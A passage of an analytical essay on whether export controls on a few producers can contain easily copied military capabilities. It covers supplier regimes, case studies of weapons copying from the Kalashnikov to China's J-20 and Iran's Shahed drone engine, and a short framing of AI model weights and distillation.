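# Whether Controls on a Few Producers Can Contain Easily Copied Military Capabilities

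## The question and the argument for controlling producers

A producer control is any rule that applies to the producers of a capability and limits who may make, export, release or give access to it. Export licences for missile parts are one example. Such controls date back to at least the eighteenth century, when Britain banned the export of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen cloth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the bans so that the United States could manufacture more for itself.

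Any such rule faces the difficulty that many may be able to copy a capability that few can invent. An inventor has to pay for every failed design without knowing whether the thing can work, while a copier knows that it works, may have a specimen to take apart (reverse engineering), and can sometimes buy ready-made what the inventor had to commission. Russia, for example, now also builds Iran's Shahed attack drone. Not every capability spreads this easily, however. Physicists have understood the principle of the atomic bomb since the 1940s, but only nine states have one.

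When do controls on the first producers of a military capability stop it from spreading, when do they only slow its spread, and when do they lead those denied it to produce it themselves? The question has recently become urgent for AI models, which others can copy as files, imitate using their outputs, or build independently.

### The argument in five premises

The case for producer controls needs all of the following to be true, at least roughly and at least for a while.

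1. The producers are few and identifiable. A government can only regulate firms or states that it can find, and it can watch ten factories more easily than ten thousand.
2. Copying needs something that only they supply. It might be a machine, a material, a part or a skill. An input that copying needs, that few can supply and that is hard to replace is a chokepoint.
3. The producers, and anyone who could replace them, will keep to the control.
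4. Copying does not become cheaper faster than the control can be tightened.
5. The containment or delay gained is worth its cost.

A control could satisfy the first four and still be a bad bargain, which is why cost has a premise of its own.

*Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), by the Office of Technology Assessment, then the technical research office of the US Congress, lists factors in the effectiveness of controls that overlap with these premises: how sophisticated the weapon is, how industrialised the target country is, how widely available the relevant dual-use goods are (goods with both civilian and military uses), how far exporting countries cooperate, and how well each of them enforces its rules. The office thought that controls had their best chance against nuclear weapons, because fissile material is difficult and costly to produce. It thought controls were unlikely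 to be a strong barrier to biological weapons, because food and drug manufacturers widely use the same basic equipment. The groups of supplier states that policed the two had largely the same members, and much of the difference lay in whether copying needed something scarce. This is good evidence that the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because it covers firms and states that do not yet make the item. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the United States was the sole producer of very few technologies useful to a weapons programme. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the government since 1969 to consider "foreign availability", meaning whether the buyer could get a comparable item elsewhere. If so, the control takes a sale from an American firm without stopping the buyer from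 getting such an item.

Defenders of unilateral controls reply that this argument is like justifying the sale of a gun to a criminal because he could have bought one from another shop. That may be right ethically, but it does not answer the practical complaint. The Office of Technology Assessment also sets out a more persuasive reply, that even an imperfect control hinders the buyer. He has to find an unscrupulous seller. He may get a handful of items when his programme needs hundreds, and then go without spare parts and technical help. He may have to use a costlier method of production, and one discovered purchase can expose the whole programme. These obstacles matter a good deal to someone who must keep a factory running for ten years, but much less to someone who needs a single copy.

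Copying can also get easier for reasons unrelated to weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that stricter environmental and safety standards were leading ordinary chemical plants to install production technology once reserved for the most toxic compounds. This moved civilian industry closer to being able to make nerve agents, without anyone leaking a weapons plant design. Governments have to revise their control lists to keep up with such changes, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says negotiating additions to the international lists often takes a long time.

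Forbidden sales are only the visible part of what firms and governments lose through export controls. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1992 the United States refused 24 licences, worth $7.4 million, for items controlled because of chemical and biological weapons, and approved potential exports worth $319.5 million. The office added that firms also lose sales they never apply for, lose customers who tire of waiting, and spend staff time on compliance. Governments must also make diplomatic concessions to the countries whose cooperation they need. The benefits are hard to see and spread across the nation, while a few firms feel the losses at once, so controls tend to meet political opposition. An excluded buyer may also respond by building its own industry, which could later supply others.

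### Containment, delay and the actors to be denied

Containment means keeping a capability from a given set of actors indefinitely. Delay means the extra time a control adds before those actors get it. Suppose one country fields a weapon in 2030. Without controls, a rival would copy it by 2033; with them, it takes until 2038. The rival is eight years behind, but the controls account for only five of those years.

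The Office of Technology Assessment defended export controls as a way to gain time for other measures, such as diplomacy, but called them "unlikely to stop a determined proliferant in the long run." It suggested that without controls, South Africa might have built dozens of nuclear weapons instead of six and been more reluctant to give them up, and Iraq might have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait. These are reasonable guesses, but the office itself thought the delay was probably impossible to quantify. They illustrate how a control can reduce the number of weapons an actor ends up with, as well as delay the first.

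There are firmer numbers for the Cold War, but they measure the gap between leader and follower, whatever its cause. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the report of a panel that had seen classified intelligence, put the Soviet Union at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technology areas. The United States was ahead in 15 of 20 militarily relevant areas in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. Some of this gap would have existed under free trade, because the Soviet system, as the panel described it, had long struggled to spread and apply the Western technology it did obtain.

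The effect of a control depends largely on who wants the weapon. A state has laboratories, intelligence services and front companies, and it can wait a decade. An armed group usually needs a finished weapon, or one it can assemble from goods on open sale. An individual has even fewer resources, but there are too many individuals for a government to negotiate with them all. The same control may therefore keep a weapon from armed groups but only delay states in acquiring it. However, states arm groups, and once a government that supplies militias has the weapon, controls on the original producers no longer prevent those militias from getting it.

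Even when controls target only states, people disagree about which ones to deny. Some of the policy camps the Office of Technology Assessment describes would concentrate on hostile governments. Others want the same rule for every country, partly because tolerable partners can become adversaries. Iran did in the late 1970s and Iraq did in the late 1980s, and both kept whatever they had already bought.

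### How the controls work

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export. In the United States, the State Department licenses munitions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and some military items. An exporter of a dual-use good looks up its classification on the Commerce list and checks whether the destination requires a licence. Even an unlisted item may need one if the buyer or the intended use is suspect. The exporter applies to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the bureau's rules as of March 2026, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, officials examine the item, its use and the reliability of every party to the deal. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application, but a department that gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Disputes go through a series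 of committees and can reach the President. The bureau must resolve or refer each case within 90 days, although the clock can stop for steps such as checks on the recipient. An approved licence covers only the item, use and parties in the application, and it is void from the start if the applicant lied.

A licence binds only the people who apply for one. The National Academies panel listed the ways in which the Soviet Union and its allies obtained controlled Western technology without permission. Spies stole it, and firms sold it illegally, usually by misdescribing the equipment or its destination. Middlemen diverted legal exports through third countries. Soviet buyers also sometimes bought equivalent products legally in countries outside the controls, such as personal computers built in Taiwan or South Korea. By 1990, diversion and legal purchase accounted for most successful acquisitions.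 Checks on recipients can catch some diversion, but they cannot stop a lawful sale by a supplier outside the controls. The panel also pointed out that export controls are not designed to prevent espionage.

To close off lawful sales, producing states must agree to apply common export rules. Such an agreement is called a supplier regime. Its members agree on lists of controlled items and guidelines for judging applications, and they share information about the licences they refuse so that a buyer refused by one country does not simply turn to another. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, describe the four main regimes and stress that the commitments are political and not legally binding; each state carries them out through its own law.

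| Regime | Origin | What it covers | Participants, end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Reaction to India's nuclear test of 1974 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology, and dual-use goods with nuclear uses | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985, after a UN investigation linked chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War to Western supplies | Goods and technology useful for chemical and biological weapons | 43 |
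| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987, founded by the G7 states | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, with the strictest rules for those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996, successor to the Cold War committee known as COCOM | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | 42 |

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, had a named adversary in the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's export of a listed item. Wassenaar has no named adversary. It aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms in general, and its members later added the aim of keeping arms from terrorists. No member can block another's sale, but any member can block a change to the common list, since all four regimes work by consensus. Export controls in this tradition also differ from sanctions. According to SIPRI, controls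 apply to all recipients, whereas sanctions single out one target to change its behaviour.

These regimes can withhold finished weapons, components, materials or knowledge, and how well a control works depends partly on which of these it covers. Finished weapons are the easiest to recognise, and withholding them most hurts actors who cannot build their own. Components and the machines that make them are harder to recognise as military goods, because many have civilian buyers. In 1983 and 1984 Japan's Toshiba Machine Company sold the Soviet Union several high-precision milling machines, with numerical controls supplied by the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The Soviet Union used the machines to mass-produce quieter naval propellers, which, according to the National Academies, made its submarines substantially harder for the United States to detect and track. Production uses up materials, such as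 the precursor chemicals for nerve agents, so the buyer has to keep coming back, which gives the controller an advantage.

Knowledge is the most awkward of the four to control, since the seller still has it after the sale and the buyer can pass it on. The United States tries to control it in the same way as goods. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, technology is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item or in conversation, and a release inside the United States is a "deemed export" that can need a licence. The Congressional Research Service reports 1,320 reviews of such licences in 2019, about 4 percent of all applications to the bureau. But the rules have a large and deliberate gap, because publicly available technology and software can fall outside them.

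### Terms for AI models

AI models raise the problem of knowledge in a new form. A developer trains a model by processing enormous quantities of text and other data on specialised chips, adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. Running a model means using the finished weights to process a new question or task, and each run takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

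Many developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent, and sell access. Customers send requests and receive outputs but never hold the weights, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and cannot take the copies back. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

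A weights file fits awkwardly among the older kinds of controlled goods. It is a finished product that can be copied as easily as a photograph, but people who obtain it do not learn from it how to train the next model. The chips are much more like Toshiba's milling machines, since they are factory-made physical goods that customs officers can count.

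## What makes a weapon easy or hard to copy

"Copying" a weapon can mean reproducing the object, matching its performance, or learning to use it as well as its inventors do, and a country can do one of these without the others. After an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, the Iranian government claimed to have reverse-engineered it. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, saw no evidence that Iran had copied anything but the frame, and the model on display had no landing gear.

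The difference between a copy that works and one that performs as well as the original matters for producer controls because buyers have different needs. A militia needs rifles that fire, and does not much need them to be as accurate as the originals. An air force that hopes to beat American fighters needs the original's performance, since a stealth aircraft that shows up on radar does not serve its purpose.

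### A rifle, a bomber and a missile

The Kalashnikov assault rifle, which the Soviet army adopted in 1949, is among the easiest modern weapons to copy. The Soviet Union shared the design with allies such as China, Poland and Bulgaria. Yugoslavia developed its own version without a licence by studying specimens, and gunsmiths in north-west Pakistan have made usable copies by hand in small workshops. At least twenty countries have produced the rifle or a close relative, and rough estimates of the total number made usually fall between 70 and 100 million. Anyone who can make the rifle also gets most of its performance and use, because the moving parts fit loosely enough that a slightly inaccurate copy still works, and a recruit can learn to fire one very quickly.

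Bombers are harder to copy. In 1944 three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet government kept them. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft as exactly as he could, and the copy, the Tu-4, first flew in 1947. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills rolled metric sizes, so engineers had to rework the thickness of the parts. They also fitted Soviet engines and guns. The Soviet Union built more than 800 Tu-4s, which performed nearly as well as the B-29. But jet fighters were already making this type of bomber obsolete, as Soviet-built MiG-15s showed against American B-29s over Korea.

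The Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking air-to-air missile, reached the Soviet Union by accident. In 1958 a Taiwanese pilot hit a Chinese fighter with one that failed to explode and stuck in the airframe. Soviet engineers studied it and had their own version, the K-13, in service by the early 1960s. The Sidewinder was deliberately simple, and the engineers learned a good deal from it about building missiles in general. But they had copied an early version, and the Americans kept improving theirs.

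Even with these specimens to take apart, the Soviet Union needed factories that could already build bombers and missiles.

### Why complexity makes copying harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copiers no longer have this kind of success. They say a copier gains on the inventor only if it can build the necessary industry fairly easily and get the inventor's know-how before the weapon is out of date. They think both conditions have become harder to meet as weapons have grown more complex.

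A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, and *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 parts make about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Gilli and Gilli call the growth in such problems exponential, but the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of parts. Most of the pairs never affect each other, but the builder has to find out which ones do. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli gave the example of a perfect component that may corrode because of its electrochemical relation to the component next to it.

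The parts have also become less tolerant of error. In a jet engine, a gap that is off by a tenth of a millimetre can matter a great deal. On the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, three screw heads that stuck out less than an eighth of an inch made the aircraft easier to detect by radar. Software is another source of error, and fighters now contain far more of it. The F-4 of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

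Fewer and fewer factories can meet such demands. During the First World War, car makers could build aircraft and tanks with the machines and skills they already had, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Military jet engines now require machine tools more precise than any commercial company has or needs. Similarly, the Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut them accurately enough. This helps explain why the machines from Toshiba were so valuable to it.

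A rich civilian economy helps a country less in copying weapons than it used to. Japan tried to copy foreign weapons at both ends of the twentieth century. In 1905 its navy mostly sailed British-built warships, but by 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships that were faster and heavier than Britain's own. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan led the world in much of high technology and had produced weapons jointly with the United States for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

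A weapon is harder to copy when the know-how behind it is spread across many people and not all written down. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Stolen drawings contain only what those engineers wrote down, and a defector can bring only a fraction of what the team knew. Even the original maker can lose the skill. From the 1990s the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material for its nuclear warheads that it had produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Recovering it took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

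Gilli and Gilli also cite a study that estimated it would cost $10 billion to restart production of the F-22, which had stopped in 2011. Some of that would presumably pay for tooling and suppliers, so Fogbank is better evidence of lost skill.

### Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two rising powers that each tried to match the best weapon of its day. Imperial Germany tried to match HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship with turbines and a main battery of only big guns, which outclassed every earlier battleship. China tried to match the American F-22, which combined stealth with powerful engines and software that merges data from many sensors. If espionage and global trade had made copying easier, China should have had less trouble than Germany.

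| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Copier's experience at the start | Little more than ten years of building warships | Soviet aircraft designs of the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to foreign know-how | Limited, and largely unused | Stolen designs, a crashed F-117, foreign licences and engines |
| Copier's military spending | Doubled, 1890–1916 | Rose about tenfold, 1991–2017 |
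| Time taken | Three to five years | About 20 years, with gaps remaining |

Germany largely matched British battleship technology despite resistance from its own admirals. The navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 and ignored it. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support, and he obstructed research on turbines. But by 1910–11 German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, and six inches of German armour plate protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit, against 2.45 percent of British ones. Hit rates depend on crews as well as guns, so they are only a rough measure of technology, but a fleet with much worse equipment would have struggled to come so close to the British rate.

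China had far more help. Its hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. Between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion on developing a fighter engine. Its stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began, which is roughly as long as the Americans took to invent the F-22. The J-20 flew with older, weaker engines because the intended ones were not ready, and one of those had exploded in a ground test in 2015. Its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, help with stability but make the aircraft easier to detect by radar from the front.

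The savings were also modest given the amount of espionage. Gilli and Gilli quote an estimate of $100–120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They call this a cost advantage of 14 to 20 percent, though their figures give 16 to 30 percent. They also consider the J-20 inferior to the F-22.

Some of the evidence about the J-20 is thin. Several claims come from anonymous sources, and the conclusion about its radar and data software is largely inferred from reported trouble with the separate software that keeps the aircraft stable. The evidence about older Chinese fighters is firmer. When China broke a licence agreement and began building its own version of the Russian Su-27, the Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian aircraft.

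Professor Robert Farley, writing in The Diplomat, objected to comparing HMS *Dreadnought* with stealth. He argued that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technology, while stealth required new research. Japan and the United States, he noted, had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. He considered precision-guided munitions a better modern counterpart, since they also combine existing parts, and China seems to have mastered them more effectively. If Farley is right, the two cases differ in the kind of weapon as well as the date, and we cannot tell which difference slowed China down. He added that governments worry a good deal about cruise and ballistic missiles, which many industrialised countries could make if they chose to.

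Gilli and Gilli replied to Farley in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that stealth has spread slowly. A Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962. The first stealth fighter entered service in the 1980s, and Russia and China both examined the one that Serbia shot down in 1999. Yet by 2019 no country besides the United States had fielded a fighter like the F-22 or a bomber like the B-2. They also argued that a second-best stealth aircraft is worth little, because small flaws let the enemy detect it from further away. I think this is a sound defence of their claims about stealth, but it doesn't answer Farley's complaint about simpler weapons.

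Horowitz and Pasandideh also responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal, and Gilli and Gilli replied there.

The evidence on Chinese fighters stops in early 2019, and some of it is out of date. China has since built hundreds of J-20s, switched the model to Chinese engines, and publicly shown a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in November 2024. American officials said that Pakistani pilots flying the Chinese J-10C shot down at least one Indian Rafale, a modern French aircraft, in May 2025. The J-10C is not a stealth aircraft, but it belongs to the older generation of fighters whose troubles Gilli and Gilli cited to support their case.

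None of this settles whether the J-20 equals the F-22. As Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2018, sensors and software are not visible in a photograph, and the result of one air battle depends on missiles and tactics as well as aircraft. They claimed only that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly, not that it was bound to fail. Their evidence therefore supports a long delay, which falls well short of containment. It also does little to show how much of the delay is due to export controls, which, as Farley noted, the article does not cover.

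### Skill that documents do not carry

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that drawings and documents do not convey. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea, observed that "we can know more than we can tell." Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy in documents or computer files, according to a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

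MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and designers' recollections to apply the distinction to the atomic bomb. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do some reinventing, even with the documents available. The bomb's first designers had underestimated the practical work, which eventually required several thousand staff at the Los Alamos laboratory. According to an article in The Independent, the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy.

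Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes how later programmes ran into the same difficulty. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the American project, and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans. However, it also had to build an entire nuclear industry, so missing skill does not account for all of that time. Livermore, the second weapons laboratory that the United States opened in 1952, is a closer test because its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two nuclear tests failed, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. They were attempting new designs, which is harder than copying, but they were skilled and worked in the same country as the Los Alamos designers.

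Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints from China in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks this help did little to speed up the Pakistani bomb, because Pakistan's engineers still had to learn how to build one. He concludes that, in general, a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. People with the right experience can shorten the process, but training them is slow. American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 designers of that standard.

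This protection can weaken as manufacturers build the skill into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Andrea Gilli told Gady that 3D printing might also make some weapon components easier to reproduce, because it relies on codified instructions and standard machines. He added that printers could not make whole engines or radars. A government that relies on the scarcity of skilled people therefore also has to watch which machines are on sale, for uranium enrichment as much as for bomb design.

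### Money and organisation

A country can also own a weapon and use it poorly. The Royal Navy, the best in the world with battleships, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a source of aircraft to spot targets for the battleships. Horowitz (2018) describes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* how the Japanese and American navies instead used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare.

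Horowitz (2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. The theory has two main variables. Financial intensity is how much money it takes to adopt an innovation. Organisational capital is the capacity to change how a force recruits, trains and operates. An innovation that requires a lot of money or organisational capital should spread slowly, and only to actors that have enough of what it requires.

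Carrier warfare demands a lot of money and reorganisation. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz finds that most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but little reorganisation, and even a crude one is enormously powerful, so a state can invest gradually and still gain a significant capability. Suicide bombing costs little but is hard for an established organisation to adopt. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long succeeded by other methods, never took it up, whereas al-Qaeda did. Horowitz's own explanation of Germany's success against Britain is that the new battleships were so much better than the old ones that a large existing fleet lost much of its value, and Germany had less to abandon. This explanation doesn't depend on complexity, which is another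 reason not to rely too much on the *Dreadnought* comparison.

The theory has weaker statistical support for terrorists than Horowitz suggested. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli reexamined his analysis of 233 groups, which used a group's age as a sign of its rigidity. He measured age from the founding year to 2006, even for groups that had dissolved long before. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These 18 may have adopted the method because it was prominent by then, not because they were more flexible than earlier groups.

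Gilli and Gilli also added a measure of how much each group stood to gain from suicide bombing, based on how mechanised its enemy's army was. In seven of their nine statistical models, Horowitz's variable was then no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Their measure is crude, as they partly admit, because suicide bombers mostly attack places that have little to do with tanks. But they are right that a group may decline a tactic because it has no use for it, and the same may be true of states that could build missiles but have not. They accept that organisation matters in other cases, and have argued that it limits the spread of drone warfare.

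### What the easily copied weapons have in common

The weapons that spread most easily have few parts, so a copier has few interactions between parts to work out. The parts fit loosely, and ordinary machines can make them. These weapons use civilian components where possible, so suppliers exist in many countries and have other customers. They require little training, so the buyer does not have to reorganise to use them. The Kalashnikov rifle has nearly all of these features, although its parts are mostly purpose-made. The J-20 fighter has none of them to any great extent.

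A weapon can become easier or harder to copy as civilian demand for its technology changes, even if the weapon itself stays the same. Horowitz expects technology from purely military research, such as stealth, to be harder to copy than technology with a large commercial market, such as AI. Complexity also protects a technology only if a copier has to rebuild it, and a finished AI model is a file that can be duplicated.

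A weapon is much easier to copy if the copier can accept a worse version. To show how expensive it is to match the leader, Gilli and Gilli quote a rule of thumb that the final 10 percent of perfection takes 40 percent of the money on most projects. By the same rule, a copier who stops at 90 percent saves 40 percent of the cost, and for many purposes the result is good enough. A stealth fighter built to that standard may lose every fight with an F-22, but a slow attack drone still reaches a power station often enough to be worth launching, particularly if the attacker can send a hundred.

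Mauro Gilli's own forecasts about drones had this problem. In 2019 he told Gady that the earlier belief that drones were cheap, easy to build and bound to spread now looked "surreal", and that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded. He had good reasons, since drones at the time were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and needed communications networks that most countries lacked. But the Shahed doesn't need much of what made those drones difficult to build and use, and it went into mass production within a few years.

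Many weapons are harder to copy than a rifle but easier than a stealth fighter. Any competent engineering industry could make much of a Sidewinder missile, but its heat-seeking guidance head required more specialised optics and electronics. Controls on the finished missile fail as soon as a capable copier obtains one, though restricting the supply of the difficult part can still slow production if that part is a chokepoint.

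## The Shahed drone: a cheap weapon copied under sanctions

The engine was probably the difficult part of the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies to a programmed target and explodes there. The drone is about 3.5 metres long, with a triangular wing and a rear propeller, and navigates by satellite signals and motion sensors. A small rocket launches it from a rack that fits on an ordinary truck. In April 2026 the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, put its range at 1,500 to 2,500 kilometres and its warhead at about 50 kilograms, though some estimates of the warhead are as low as 20. Analysts think each drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 to produce, according to *China is still supplying drone factories in Iran, Russia despite U.S. sanctions*, a May 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times.

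Iran may have copied the airframe too. Defence analysts cited in CNA's *US debuts LUCAS kamikaze drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* believe that the Shahed derives from the Harpy, an Israeli drone that China and Taiwan have also imitated. Most of the drone is easy to copy because the airframe is mostly fibreglass and the electronics are sold openly. The engine is harder because it has to be light, run for hours and cost little enough to throw away. Iran took the engine's design from a small German company, Limbach Flugmotoren.

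### How Iran copied the engine

Limbach's L550E is a four-cylinder engine of about 50 horsepower. Iran probably obtained up to 34 of them in 2005 and 2006 through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, according to the Wisconsin Project's *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, a December 2025 history of the engine that draws on leaked American diplomatic cables. German officials gave American diplomats the same number but said that Limbach shipped the engines to a Dutch firm, which sent them on to Iran between March 2005 and October 2006, according to US Embassy Berlin's *German Prosecutors Investigating Delivery of German Engines to Iranian UAV Program* (2007). The officials had also investigated a Taiwanese firm but found no link to these deliveries.

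Limbach said it needed no licence to sell to another EU country and had not known the engines were going to Iran. The German authorities believed it had known, and federal prosecutors opened a case in May 2007, seven months after the last shipment. By then Iran had more than enough engines to take apart.

In 2010 Yousef Aboutalebi, an Iranian drone entrepreneur with links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, claimed to have reverse-engineered engines comparable to American, British and German ones. By March 2011 his company, Mado, was advertising a copy of the L550E under the name MD550. The advertisement is weak evidence that Mado could manufacture the engine, but in June 2013 Syrian rebels brought down an Ababil-3, an Iranian reconnaissance drone, that appeared to contain an MD550.

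Better proof came from Ukraine, where investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found on battlefields, examined 20 Iranian drones and munitions between November 2022 and March 2023. About half were Shahed-136s. *German technology stolen by Iran almost 20 years ago* (Lozovenko, 2023) reports that the investigators found Mado's markings on the engines' spark plug caps. *New Evidence Confirms Identity of Iranian Drone Engine Maker* (Conflict Armament Research, 2023) notes that the European Union, Britain and the United States had sanctioned Mado in December 2022. The company had been advertising the engine for more than eleven years.

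### Limbach's Chinese owners

A few dozen smuggled engines are enough to copy from, but Iran needed thousands because each drone destroys its engine when it flies. That required either a large factory of its own or a steady supplier of parts, and the Wisconsin Project suspects that some of the supply came from China.

In December 2011 the family that owned Limbach sold it to Shuide Chen, a businessman in Germany originally from Xiamen, China. In November 2012 another businessman, Congming Chen, founded Xiamen Limbach to make and sell the engines in China. His company Fujian Delong bought the German firm outright in 2017 and kept Shuide Chen as managing director. From then on, at the latest, the German and Chinese businesses could easily share drawings, suppliers and experienced staff.

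In September 2013, a Beijing drone company called Micropilot began advertising an engine that was also named the MD550. It was reportedly the only seller apart from Mado. Perhaps Mado was making more engines than Iran's forces wanted and sold the surplus in China. But Mado has also bought engine parts there. According to the US Treasury, a Hong Kong company founded by Aboutalebi's Chinese business partner recently spent more than $450,000 on aluminium castings and spark plug caps. This makes the surplus theory less likely, although a recent purchase is poor evidence of what Mado was buying ten years earlier.

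The Wisconsin Project calls this evidence circumstantial, and it does not prove that any Limbach company sold engines or parts to Iran, let alone knowingly. But the Project argues that the owners probably knew by 2013 or 2014 that copies of their engine were on sale in Iran and China, and should have taken precautions. The European Union went further when it sanctioned Xiamen Limbach in December 2024, saying it suspected the company of sharing the L550 design with makers of Shahed engines. However, a government can sanction a company on suspicion, without proving its case in court.

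More direct evidence comes from emails that Xiamen Victory Technology sent on 5 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States, offering L550 engines to potential Iranian customers. One accidentally reached Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's own website. Caves (2026) notes in *Victory and Profit* that the company's website described it as Limbach's partner in China and carried a Limbach promotional video. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it had exported no engines to Iran or Russia, and Caves considers it an open question whether any Iranian customer completed a purchase. The email is good evidence that the company was willing to sell in 2026, but it provides little evidence about who supplied Mado while Iran was developing the drone.

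### Russia buys a licence

Iran showed a drone shaped like the Shahed in December 2014, then did not show it publicly again until 2019. In September 2019, attackers used the Shahed-131, a smaller related model, against Saudi oil facilities and reportedly halved the country's oil output for a time. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that Iran supplies, claimed responsibility, but the United States believed Iran had organised the attack.

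Russia received its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026). That November, Russia agreed to pay about $1.75 billion for the drones and the means to make them. The terms come from files that hackers took from Sahara Thunder, an Iranian front company, and published in 2024. C4ADS's *Airborne Axis* (2025) checks their contents against corporate records, flight data and recovered drones, but C4ADS does not vouch for the files.

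Under the agreement, Iran would supply 6,000 drone kits, along with blueprints and source code for parts such as the engine and the avionics. It would also provide 600,000 hours of training, or 300 person-years at 2,000 hours a year, half in Iran and half at Alabuga, an industrial zone in the Russian region of Tatarstan. Russia wanted to make 2,400 drones a year and to carry out at least 90 percent of the production itself. Even for a crude drone, Russia arranged to get kits and training as well as designs.

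The files list a price of $193,000 per kit, although Iran had quoted a production cost of $30,000 to $50,000. C4ADS thinks the price probably included extras such as training, infrastructure and licences. Russia paid partly in gold bars, which The Insider's *U.S. levies sanctions on suppliers to Iran’s defense industry* values at about $104 million.

Alabuga began by assembling Iranian kits, and by mid-2023 it was mass-producing the drone under the Russian name Geran-2. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highlights of Institute Assessment of Alabuga Drone Documents*, Conflict Armament Research concluded that Russia had used a Russian-made version in July 2023, which would put the project months ahead of the schedule in leaked factory documents. The institute cautioned that these drones might have been Iranian variants or repaired Iranian drones.

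A second factory, at Izhevsk, began making its own version in 2023, known as the Garpiya. Its engineers replaced the Iranian design part by part:

- Foam took the place of the honeycomb filling in the airframe.
- A Russian satellite receiver and a simpler Russian flight controller replaced the Iranian ones.
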